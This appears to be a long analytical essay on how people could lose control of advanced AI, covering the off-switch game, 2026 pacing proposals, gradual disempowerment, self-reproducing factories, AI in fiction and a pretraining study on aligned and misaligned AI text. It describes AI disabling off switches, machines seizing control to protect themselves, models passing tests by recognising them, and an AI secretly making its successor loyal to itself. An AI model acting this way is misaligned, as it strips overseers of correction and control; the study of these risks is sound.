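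Higher stakes can restore the robot's incentive to defer. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.99 but −1,000 with probability 0.01. Acting without asking is then worth −0.1 on average, so the robot should consult the person even if she is wrong almost half the time. A cautious superintelligence might therefore defer about drastic actions and act alone on minor ones. People may also remain the best judges of what they want, even if the machine knows more about everything else.

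Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, which is more hopeful than assuming a fixed error rate. This is plausible for choices that people understand, but a superintelligence's most important plans may also be the hardest to follow. Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot extremely unsure of what the person wants, either, because too much uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. The robot might also disable its off switch, learn what the person wants in some other way, and then decide for itself.

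Even when the game goes well, the robot lets people switch it off because doing so serves its own goal. Its compliance results from good alignment rather than control in the strict sense, so the game offers no protection against a machine whose training gave it the wrong goal.

### Limits and pacing in late 2026

Control became a practical problem for AI companies before anyone had built a superintelligence. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed it was safe to release their strongest internal models. According to Axios, those models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

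The report is good evidence that control is already difficult with systems that aren't superintelligent, although employees' fears aren't a measurement and a company may design its tests to provoke failures. Keeping the models inside the company is only a partial remedy, as Anthropic acknowledged in its response. An internal model can still write code and help build its successor.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

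At Pachocki's suggestion, they propose perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit based on perplexity to push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. If Kaplan is right, a company could stay under the limit while its models became much more dangerous.

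Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers legislation. His plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. It would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules for their own benefit.

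Both proposals are meant to solve the problem of competition that Vinge described. A company that restricts its own models may fall behind, but if every leading company accepts the same restrictions, none loses its place. The waiting period would also slow recursive self-improvement directly. If each generation of models takes six months to develop and must then wait 90 days before it can help develop the next, the full cycle takes about nine months, and the same number of improvements takes about 50% longer.

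Extra time helps only if evaluators can use it to learn something, and a model that recognises tests could pass them for 90 days as easily as for one day. The restrictions would also have to apply to every developer close to the frontier. An American law would not apply to Chinese companies, whose best openly available model was about three months behind the best public American ones in December 2026. If those companies didn't accept similar rules, a 90-day wait could use up most of the American lead.

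## Dependence between people and machines

People could lose control of machines without any conflict, simply because switching the machines off would do too much harm. This becomes more likely the more people depend on the machines. Whether machines could carry on without people, the sixth claim in the familiar picture, depends instead on how much the machines rely on people. Either kind of dependence could deepen while the other stayed the same.

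### Butler's argument from dependence

Butler, in *Erewhon*, returned to the subject of his 1863 letter. The novel's narrator discovers a country without modern machinery. Centuries earlier, a professor had written a treatise, "The Book of the Machines", which persuaded the inhabitants to destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years. (They settled on that number after a long dispute about a mangle that washerwomen used.)

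The professor thinks machines could escape human control just by remaining useful, and he doesn't expect them to rebel. He says people would be extinct in six weeks if they lost all their tools and the knowledge of how to make more. He therefore recommends destroying only the machines that people can still do without. He adds that anyone who fails to improve machines falls behind competitors who do, so each person has a good reason to keep improving them even if everybody would be safer with fewer.

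A second Erewhonian author replies that machines are only extra limbs, and that a human being is a "machinate mammal". On this view, depending on a spade is no more sinister than depending on a hand. The reply has some force. People in a large city would soon fall ill without sewers, but the sewers don't control them. Dependence takes away people's power only if the thing they depend on no longer responds to what they want and they can't stop or replace it. Butler's professor explains why people might be unable to stop the machines, but not why the machines would no longer serve them.

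### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, offer the missing explanation. They argue that people could lose their influence even if AI improved in small steps and no AI system ever tried to seize power. They use "alignment" for whole societies as well as for AI systems, meaning the degree to which an economy, a state or a culture gives people what they want. Their argument has six steps:

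1. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without people's work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
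5. Failures spread. A company that grows rich through automation can use its money to change the law, and then grow richer.
6. If all these systems drift away from what people want, people may end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and workers have received about 60 percent of GDP for over a century. Shops sell coffee because people like it and have money, which most of them earn by working. If AI did the work, that money would go elsewhere, and businesses would serve whoever received it.

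Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive this change, much as Butler's professor did. A company that insisted on close human oversight would lose customers to faster rivals. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, leaving employers with even less choice. Workers might get no early warning from their wages. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI can do only some tasks, then collapse before it can do them all.

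States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence helped make states more responsive to their citizens. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, were autocracies that needed educated workers, and they became democracies about two generations after they began investing in education. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey an order to fire on a crowd. An automated police force wouldn't refuse, and it might predict a protest early enough to prevent it.

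The argument about culture is more speculative. An ideology that destroys everyone who believes in it normally dies out, which limits how harmful a lasting ideology can be. If AI systems could write, spread and act on ideas without people, that limit would disappear. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models adopt the same character. But people did much of the spreading, and the harm was small.

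Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking share of influence. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Neither has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it.

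### Builders who expect to hand over control

Kulveit and colleagues describe a disempowerment that nobody chooses, but some people who build AI now expect to choose it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with an AI developer at one of the large companies who expected a superintelligence, benevolent if all went well, to rule humanity permanently. He said he would have preferred something else but saw no alternative, and that he was more afraid of everyone dying.

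Teslo had moved to the city three weeks earlier and found this attitude fairly common. Many people there regard "handover", in which humanity survives but entrusts its future to AI, as one of the better possible outcomes. The writer Scott Alexander has defended a version of it, on condition that people first satisfy themselves that the AI is fully aligned. (Whether a handover would be good is a separate question.)

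A few weeks of conversations can't show how many AI developers think this way, and Teslo points out that the people who build a technology are not especially good at predicting its effect on society. The report is better evidence of how willing developers are to resist a handover. Those who believe it is inevitable have little reason to design systems that people could later take back control of, so their belief could help bring it about.

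### Whether ownership, votes and institutions would protect people

The most obvious objection is that people own the machines. If AI does all the work, its owners receive the profits, so people could live comfortably without wages. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's reply that the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

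Different growth rates could make this happen again. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that a fully automated economy could double about once a year if it reinvested everything, and every 20 months if it reinvested half. Suppose people and a group of AI-run companies start with equal holdings. The companies reinvest everything, while people reinvest half their income and live on the rest. After ten years, people's holdings would have doubled six times, to 64 times their original size, and the companies' holdings ten times, to 1,024 times their original size. People would then own about 6 percent of the total.

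Ownership would therefore protect people from poverty much better than it would protect their influence. It would do little for anyone who owned nothing to begin with, and it is only as secure as the courts and police that enforce it.

Votes might help those without property. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which people lose even this protection, because robots become legal persons, take over nearly all work and eventually outnumber human voters. But governments would first have to give robots the vote, a conspicuous step they could refuse to take. A more likely danger is that people would keep their votes while governments had less and less reason to respect the results.

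*Rentier states*, which get their income from oil or other resources instead of taxing their citizens' work, are the main evidence for this danger. Binder warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a "token tax" on AI, makes the same comparison and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is false of Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most people are fairly well off. The Gulf monarchies do show that a government with its own income can keep its subjects comfortable while giving them little say in how they are governed.

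Norway is a counterexample, because it was a stable democracy when it discovered oil in 1969 and still is. This suggests that good institutions can survive large resource revenues if they exist before the money arrives, which supports *Position*'s advice to pass taxes on AI before governments lose the incentive. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and there is no example yet of a democracy that doesn't.

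The treatment of pensioners is another reason for hope. Rich democracies spend heavily on people who have stopped working, partly because pensioners vote and partly because younger people care about their parents and expect to grow old themselves. So work isn't the only source of political influence. But the officials who count pensioners' votes and pay their pensions are people, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about a state in which machines have replaced those officials.

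Kulveit and colleagues probably also overestimate how much power people gain from being needed. Being needed gives people power only if they can collectively refuse to work. Plantation owners in the American South depended completely on enslaved workers, who had almost no influence over the society they supported.

Institutions could also adapt. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal for a kind of corporation through which AI agents would act, responds to the worry about disempowerment by arguing that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, and that governments could redistribute them, especially to people who lose their jobs. It adds that governments could deal with other kinds of disempowerment politically. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution shifts the burden from the economy to the state, because citizens would rely on payments from a government that no longer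 depends on their taxes. Redistribution is still better than none, but it works as a safeguard only if something else keeps the state responsive to its citizens.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects more broadly that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and so describe societies that slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In real societies, people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. Jedlička expects that the mere prospect of superintelligence could set off major conflict before the technology arrives, and calls such a break a "social singularity".

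This is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss several ways people might resist, including regulation, taxes and stronger democratic processes. But they focus more on why such measures might fail than on when they would succeed. Events in late 2026 partly support Jedlička, since even the heads of leading AI companies were proposing limits on their own industry.

Opposition makes the outcome harder to predict, but it doesn't remove the competitive pressure. Binder argues that if one country banned automated industry, another would build it and become vastly richer. Kulveit and colleagues explain convincingly how people could lose influence, but their case that this will happen is much weaker. Most safeguards that might prevent this loss would be far easier to introduce while governments and employers still needed people.

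### What machines would need to continue without people

Machines would disconnect, in Roden's sense, if they could function and reproduce outside the human system. To do so, an AI system would need electricity, working chips, repairs and a supply of replacements.

If all human labour stopped tomorrow, most data centres would lose power quickly, because power stations need fuel and grids need operators. A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries might last much longer. If 5 percent of its processors failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still be working after about 13 years. To last indefinitely, machines would have to make their own replacements, including replacements for the machines that make them.

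Engineers call this the problem of *closure*. A system has closure if it can supply itself with all the materials, parts and techniques it needs to operate and copy itself. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) shows why claims about self-reproducing machines mean little without closure. If a robot completes another of the same kind by inserting a missing fuse, it has in a sense reproduced, but someone else built nearly all of the new robot.

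Freitas and Zachary (1981) break closure into three requirements:

- *Matter closure.* The system can extract and shape every material it contains.
- *Energy closure.* It can generate enough power, in the right form.
- *Information closure.* It can direct all the work without outside help.

They also give a simple condition for parts. Making a part requires tools, the tools have parts, and those parts require more tools. Let *r* be the average number of new kinds of part that each kind adds to the list. A factory that starts with 1,000 kinds will need

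1,000 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = 1,000 / (1 − *r*)

kinds in all, provided that *r* is below 1. If *r* is 0.5, the total is 2,000, and if it is 0.9, the total is 10,000. If *r* is 1 or more, the list never ends and the factory can't be self-sufficient. Even a complete list isn't enough, because the factory must also make each part in sufficient numbers and fast enough.

The world's industry as a whole achieves parts closure, since its machines make all its other machines, but people work at almost every stage. Freitas and Zachary wrote that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy, and the question still seems to be open.

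### The lunar factory

Freitas and Zachary describe how a NASA study group tried to design such an economy for the Moon in the summer of 1980. Rockets would deliver a 100-ton "seed", roughly the payload of four Apollo missions. Robots would melt lunar soil with focused sunlight to pave a platform, then mine the soil around it. Other machines would extract the useful elements, turn them into parts and assemble the parts. A roof of solar cells over these machines would supply about 1.7 megawatts. After a year of setting up, the factory would produce 100 tons of its own components every year.

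If each 100 tons took a year to copy itself, the factory could make about 13 million tons a year after 18 years, including the setup year. Freitas and Zachary's figure for the same date is over 4 billion tons, roughly the world's annual industrial output at that time. Their figure is higher because they assume, more optimistically, that every finished machine immediately starts helping to build the next copy, so the factory grows about 2.7-fold a year instead of doubling.

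The weak point was matter closure. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that 90 to 96 percent closure was possible. The remaining 4 to 10 percent consisted of "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Importing 4 percent from Earth would mean shipping 4 tons in the first year of production and more than 500,000 tons a year once annual production reached 13 million tons. Closure by weight also understates the dependence, because a robot that is 96 percent complete by weight still doesn't work without a processor.

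Freitas and Zachary called the design a proof of principle and its numbers crude estimates. Since then, AI has probably helped most with information closure. The lunar factory's computer would have had to plan production, diagnose faults and deal with surprises without human help, which no program could do in 1980. Today's AI agents can do a growing part of this work, but the vitamin parts are still a problem.

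### How fast a robot economy could grow

Binder assumes that AI can do any intellectual job at a competitive price, and that it can therefore also control robots. John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can expand by feeding its output back into production. Binder applies this method to the American *input-output tables* for 2017, government records of what each of 402 industries buys from every other. He finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an introduction to an interview with Binder, says the result holds even with heavy regulation.

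Today's economy can't grow like this because it can't manufacture workers. Extra factories would have no one to run them, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces what has worn out. A robot that cost $30,000 and replaced labour worth $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of working day and night.

The yearly doubling applies to an economy that is already automated, and reaching that point would take longer. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. He adds that if one task in twenty still required people, production could grow twentyfold before the economy ran short of workers, since everyone whose job AI had taken could do the remaining tasks. This is a good answer to the objection that a few jobs will be hard to automate. But those jobs would still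 prevent disconnection, because an economy that is 95 percent automated would stop if people stopped working.

Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly slow growth, because they make up a small share of output. This finding applies if chips are expensive, but not if nobody can make them. The United States also bought many of its most advanced chips from abroad in 2017, so its tables are an imperfect guide to what making them requires.

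### Robots and chips in 2026

The robots to run such an economy don't exist yet. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing because the machines could do little useful work. Manufacturers make far more industrial robot arms, about 570,000 a year, but production of those has been doubling only about every eight years.

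The scarcest components are precision reducers, gearboxes that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. Current production would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry used any. If robots suddenly became useful enough at the end of 2027 to create almost unlimited demand, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Robots that helped build other robots could speed this up, but probably only after factories had made the first few waves.

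Chips are much harder to make than reducers. Denain and Rivière note that reducers require precision in micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need clean rooms. The most advanced chips also require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Each machine contains more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. A machine economy would have to reproduce that whole supply network or design simpler chips it could make by itself. Those chips would be slower, but a machine doesn't have to be the best available to be independent.

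Closure therefore appears to be many years away at the present pace, and nobody knows how much a superintelligence could shorten the wait. It might design products with fewer kinds of parts, which would lower *r* in Freitas and Zachary's formula, but it would still have to build and test the equipment to make them.

### The two dependences together

People's loss of influence and machines' independence can occur separately, which allows four combinations.

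| | People can still shape their future | People can no longer shape their future |
|---|---|---|
| **Machines need human labour** | AI in 2026: people run the power stations and chip factories and can pass laws about AI | AI systems run companies and governments, and people keep them supplied because they would go hungry if the systems stopped |
| **Machines can continue without human labour** | A self-copying factory on the Moon obeys its owners, or simply leaves people alone | An automated economy takes the resources that people need, or keeps them in comfort without a say |

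The upper right corner is close to the world Butler imagined. Because the machines need human labour, they would have a reason to keep people alive and working, but not to obey them. People could try to regain power by refusing to work, though they would suffer as soon as the machines stopped and might find it hard to organise under constant surveillance. In the lower left corner, machines have become independent but rule nobody. If the lunar factory ran for a century after people forgot about it, it would be posthuman by Roden's 2013 definition but might make no difference to life on Earth.

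While machines still need human labour, people who have lost their influence have at least one realistic way to get it back. By the standard of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, their disempowerment is therefore not yet permanent. It could become permanent once machines can make their own vitamin parts.

But most people would probably lose this leverage much earlier. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need only 40,000 to 120,000 staff. The suppliers, mines and chip plants would need many more workers, but still only a small share of the world's more than eight billion people. Whoever controlled the machines could pay those workers well enough to keep them from striking, and everyone else would have no work to withhold.

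## Machine superintelligence in fiction, and whether stories are evidence

Writers imagined intelligent machines long before engineers could build any. In *The automaton chronicles*, Cave and Dihal (2018) find perhaps the oldest example in the *Iliad*, where the god Hephaestus is helped at his forge by golden handmaidens he made, who can think and speak. They trace a change from fantasies of loyal helpers to fears of creatures that might supersede humanity. Modern writers, from Samuel Butler in *Erewhon* onwards, disagree about how people would lose control, and several imagine it happening without a war.

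### Revolt

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921) introduced the word "robot", from a Slavonic word for forced labour. *Life, but not as we know it* (Goode, 2018) calls it the first science fiction story about a machine rebellion. In the play, a factory makes robots from artificial flesh and sells them so cheaply that people stop working and then stop having children. Governments arm the robots to fight their wars. One of the factory's scientists secretly makes some robots more like people. The robots then revolt and kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

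The robots aren't superintelligent, and their victory nearly wipes them out. Each one lasts about twenty years, and they can't make any more because the wife of the factory's general manager has burned the formula. They beg Alquist to rediscover it, but he doesn't know how. This puts them in the position of Butler's machines, which rule over people but can't reproduce without them. Čapek saves them with something close to a miracle, when two robots fall in love and Alquist sends them off as a new Adam and Eve.

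Goode points out that people often read plays like Čapek's as comments on the time in which they were written, in this case on the oppression of industrial workers. That helps explain why Čapek's robots rebel out of something like resentment, a motive real machines might never have.

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the American government gives control of its nuclear missiles to Colossus, a computer sealed inside a mountain. Its designers make sure that nobody can switch it off, so that an enemy can't. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a link to it. The two machines start with simple arithmetic and soon reach mathematics that no human has seen. When the frightened leaders of both countries cut the link, the machines fire nuclear missiles until the leaders restore it. Colossus then takes over the world, promising to end war.

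Colossus's designers gave it a benign goal, keeping the peace, and it protects its link and its weapons because it needs them to do that. Jones wrote a fairly complete example of instrumental convergence more than forty years before Bostrom named the thesis.

### Departure

In *Golem XIV* (1981), by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, the American military builds a series of increasingly capable computers to plan its strategy. The fourteenth Golem declares that it has no interest in the Pentagon's doctrines or in America's position in the world. Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence in fiction* explains that the computer considers war and violence illogical. It lectures scientists instead, first about humanity, which it considers a rather poor product of evolution, and later about itself, and then it stops talking. Another machine, Honest Annie, never took any interest in talking to people.

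In the film *Her* (2013), a lonely man named Theodore falls in love with Samantha, an operating system with a woman's voice. She eventually admits that she is talking to 8,316 others at the same time and is in love with 641 of them. The operating systems then upgrade themselves so they no longer need matter to run on, and they leave. Murphy's *You Feel Real to Me, Samantha* treats the ending as a case study of how much posthuman communication depends on matter.

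As a forecast, the ending skips the hardest part, which is how Samantha would get her own power stations and chip factories. A real Samantha would need them before she could go anywhere, because every known computer is a physical thing that needs energy and repairs. But Lem and the film's director, Spike Jonze, both noticed that a superintelligence might have no reason to rule people, a possibility that stories of revolt leave out.

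### Benevolent rule

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels (1987–2012) describe a civilisation in which nobody needs money or has to work, and superintelligent machines called Minds run the spaceships and artificial worlds. In *The Player of Games* (1988), Jernau Gurgeh, a master of board games, travels to the cruel Empire of Azad, where success in a vast and complicated game decides who becomes emperor. The Minds have picked him because his success will help to bring the empire down, but he thinks he is there only to compete. A small robot blackmailed him into going, and he never finds out that it was working for the organisation that sent him.

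The result is arguably good for almost everybody, but neither Gurgeh nor the citizens of Azad chose it. People in the Culture are very free in their own lives but have little say over its largest decisions. In the first Culture novel, *Consider Phlebas* (1987), Banks gives this objection to a sympathetic character, Horza, who fights for the Culture's enemies because he thinks machines have taken it over.

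Banks explains why the Minds stay, but not how anyone made them kind. In *Look to Windward* (2000), an AI built without any cultural bias always abandons the physical universe at once, so the Culture gives its Minds some of its own character. In Banks's fiction, then, a superintelligence normally leaves, as in Lem's ending, and benevolent rule results from careful design.

### Obsolescence

In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), people lose control of the economy because they are too slow. As Roden describes it, a system called Economics 2.0 matches supply and demand too quickly for anyone with a "narrative chain" of personal consciousness to keep up. Autonomous programs trade with one another and have a record of bids and requests in place of a first-person point of view. The system makes enhanced people as redundant as ordinary ones and breaks up inhabited planets for more productive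 uses.

The future in *Accelerando* resembles the absolute disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues later described, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy. Stross also suggests that consciousness could be a competitive disadvantage. To take part in Economics 2.0, people would have to stop being persons in the ordinary sense, so even joining the machines wouldn't preserve much of humanity.

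### Writing a mind cleverer than the author

Early in his career, Vinge proposed a story about the first human with greatly amplified intelligence. The editor John W. Campbell rejected it, writing, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Campbell was partly wrong, because writers can fake some kinds of superiority. A detective novelist knows the murderer from the start and can spend a month on a deduction that the detective makes in a second. The same trick works for a machine that is merely fast, but not for a mind with better ideas than the author's, since the author would have to have those ideas first.

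In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge avoided the problem by changing the laws of nature. He divides the galaxy into zones, each with its own limit on intelligence, and superhuman Powers can live only in the outermost one. Most of the action takes place further in, among minds that readers can follow. When human researchers wake a hostile Power called the Blight, readers see whole civilisations fall to it but never learn how it thinks. Another Power has rebuilt a man, Pham Nuwen, as its go-between with people. As the Blight kills it, that Power leaves pieces of its knowledge in him, which he acts on without understanding.

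Ted Chiang's very short story "The Evolution of Human Science" (2000) is written as an editorial in a scientific journal. "Metahumans" are so far ahead that human scientists no longer make original discoveries, and instead translate and interpret what the metahumans publish and take apart their devices to see how they work. The metahumans are enhanced people rather than machines. They are produced by a treatment before birth, so parents who accept it must expect to raise a child they will never understand.

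Other writers use similar devices. Golem simplifies its thoughts for its audience and then goes silent. Samantha tells Theodore that their relationship is like a book she loves but reads so slowly that the spaces between the words have become almost infinite. Stross and Jones mostly show effects, such as dismantled planets and unfamiliar mathematics, without the reasoning behind them. Banks's Minds chat like witty people, which makes them enjoyable characters, but readers have to take most of their intelligence on trust.

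Phelan (2023), in *Images of Potential and Capture*, argues that cinema's visual conventions and its need for a mass audience limit how posthuman the machines in *Her* and *Ex Machina* can be. Roden (2015), in *Post-singularity entities in film and tv*, describes speculative posthumanism as a rejection of human-centred thinking about the long-run effects of technology. Most machines in films are still conceived in human terms, because they want love, freedom or revenge, much as people do.

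We can't infer from these stories that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible. Novelists can't explain its ideas because they don't have them, but people living alongside a real one could ask it questions and examine its work.

### How dominant the story of revolt is

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works and identified four hopes, each paired with a parallel fear.

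| Hope | Parallel fear |
|---|---|
| *Immortality*: much longer lives | *Inhumanity*: losing one's identity |
| *Ease*: a life free of work | *Obsolescence*: becoming redundant |
| *Gratification*: AI fulfils people's desires | *Alienation*: people become redundant to one another |
| *Dominance*: power over others | *Uprising*: AI turns against people |

Loss of control links the two columns. The government in *Colossus* wants dominance, but it gives up control of its own weapon, which then rises against it. Theodore's case in *Her* is milder, since his companion satisfies him completely until she chooses to leave.

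Revolt is one of several fears in the survey, and some of the others don't require a superintelligence. A machine of modest ability could take someone's job or replace their friends. But a list of categories can't show how common each fear is, because a few clear examples are enough to put a fear on the list. It also doesn't show how many people each story reached, and *The Terminator* (1984) has had a far larger audience than anything by Lem.

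Goode looks at the best-known films and books and finds that machines more intelligent than people usually rebel against humans. He notes that journalists still refer to Skynet, the AI in *The Terminator*, both to frighten readers and to mock anyone who takes the danger seriously. So revolt probably dominates popular discussion, even though fiction as a whole is more varied.

Many of the films also end the same way. *Eschatological Technophobia* (2024), an essay from a philosophy department, describes a common plot in which machines judge humanity unfavourably and a hero recovers just in time to prove them wrong. The hero wins through self-sacrifice, wild gambles and unearned confidence, which the machines supposedly can't copy. This flatters the audience, but there's no reason to expect a real superintelligence to be bad at dealing with opponents who take wild risks.

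### What a story can prove

Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that when he brought up advanced AI, people responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots more than half the time. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* gives several reasons why they shouldn't. One is that storytellers have to entertain. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humankind suddenly dies out without warning, though this may be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots.

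Novelists also have to pick one outcome and fill in the details, while a forecaster can give three outcomes and a probability for each. Each added detail makes the plot less probable, as with the six claims in the familiar picture, but also makes the story more convincing to read.

Yudkowsky's most interesting point is that a story can raise a question that no evidence has made worth asking. Picking out one possibility from 2^100 equally likely ones takes 100 bits of information. He says that someone who asks whether AI will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, is considering a 100-bit claim without the 98 bits of evidence needed to make it worth considering. The numbers are only illustrative, but such questions do turn the conversation into an argument about one scriptwriter's idea, and people never discuss the other possibilities.

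Yudkowsky admits to having made the mistake of treating fiction as evidence himself. Somebody claimed that Vinge didn't expect brain-computer interfaces to increase intelligence much, and cited Tunç Blumenthal, an advanced but not very powerful character in one of his novels. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a man who didn't exist. He concedes that a novelist's choices may reveal something about the novelist's own forecast. Vinge's opinion is worth having, but his essay is a better source for it than his novels.

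In probability theory, an observation is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Čapek wrote about a revolt of robots before anyone had built an electronic computer, and audiences would enjoy such stories whether or not real machines were dangerous. The number of films about killer robots is therefore almost no evidence of how likely real ones are.

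The best defence of fiction is that it works out consequences. A philosopher can write in one sentence that a government might give a computer control of its missiles, but a novelist has to decide what happens next. In Jones's novel, a rival government does the same, and the two machines communicate more with each other than with their owners. Readers can judge whether that follows without believing that it will happen. In *Transparent Minds in Science Fiction*, Matthews (2023) makes the more ambitious claim that science fiction can give new insight into possible future states of consciousness in people and machines.

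Goode defends stories for a different reason. He thinks the public needs "evocative stories" as well as knowledge to engage with a subject as technical as AI. He accepts that many existing stories are misleading, and suggests reframing them or writing new ones.

Stories are useful for working out consequences, but novelists decide what those consequences are. Roden observes that Stross can stipulate that Economics 2.0 is dreadful, while people who met real posthumans might find them much harder to judge. Banks can likewise stipulate that the Minds are kind. A good story can show that an outcome is conceivable, or that an argument has overlooked something, but judging whether the outcome is probable requires evidence from outside the story.

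### Whom the story serves

O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, asks in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025) who gains when people believe the familiar picture. He thinks an old theme of science fiction now serves as a political forecast. In his view, the people who talk most about superintelligence are those building it, and the story makes them look indispensable and helps to justify enormous investments and valuations. It also draws attention away from harm that AI already does, for example to warehouse workers whose every movement an algorithm monitors, or to the people who look at images of abuse all day to train content filters.

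He is especially suspicious of forecasts that human-level AI is five to twenty years away. Researchers have made similar forecasts since the mid-twentieth century. He argues that this timeline is short enough to justify spending money now but long enough to put off accountability. He takes executives' claim that nobody can stop progress to mean that nobody can stop the executives themselves.

O'Sullivan says the story promotes AI research. That is a good reason to discount what AI companies say about their own importance, but not to think the forecast is false, because people can profit from a true belief just as easily as from a false one. Butler, Turing and Good described machines taking control before there was an AI industry to benefit, and Yudkowsky wants to shut the research down. The complaint that the predicted dates keep moving is also weaker now that AI systems prove theorems that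 mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

O'Sullivan's strongest claim is that who controls AI is a political choice whether or not superintelligence arrives, and that talk of inevitability makes people forget this. Novelists may contribute to the problem, since most of them begin their stories after somebody has built the machine. But his essay sets present harms too sharply against future ones, since some measures, such as rules that let outsiders inspect AI companies, could help with both.

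### Stories as training data

Even a story that is worthless as evidence could affect how AI behaves, because language models learn from text that includes science fiction. If most of that text describes treacherous machines, a model playing the part of an AI assistant might imitate them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training language models from scratch on different collections of text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens.

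One model learned from ordinary web text. A second learned from web text after the researchers had filtered out most discussion of AI, along with fictional villains such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus a small share, about 1 percent, of documents written by other AI models. In one model's documents, AI systems in difficult situations chose the misaligned action, and in the other's they chose the aligned one. The documents included research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and film plots.

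The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one scenario, an AI system designing its successor must decide whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly to the system's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers held back the rest to test whether any effect would spread to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

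| Training text | Scenarios that the documents covered | Scenarios held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

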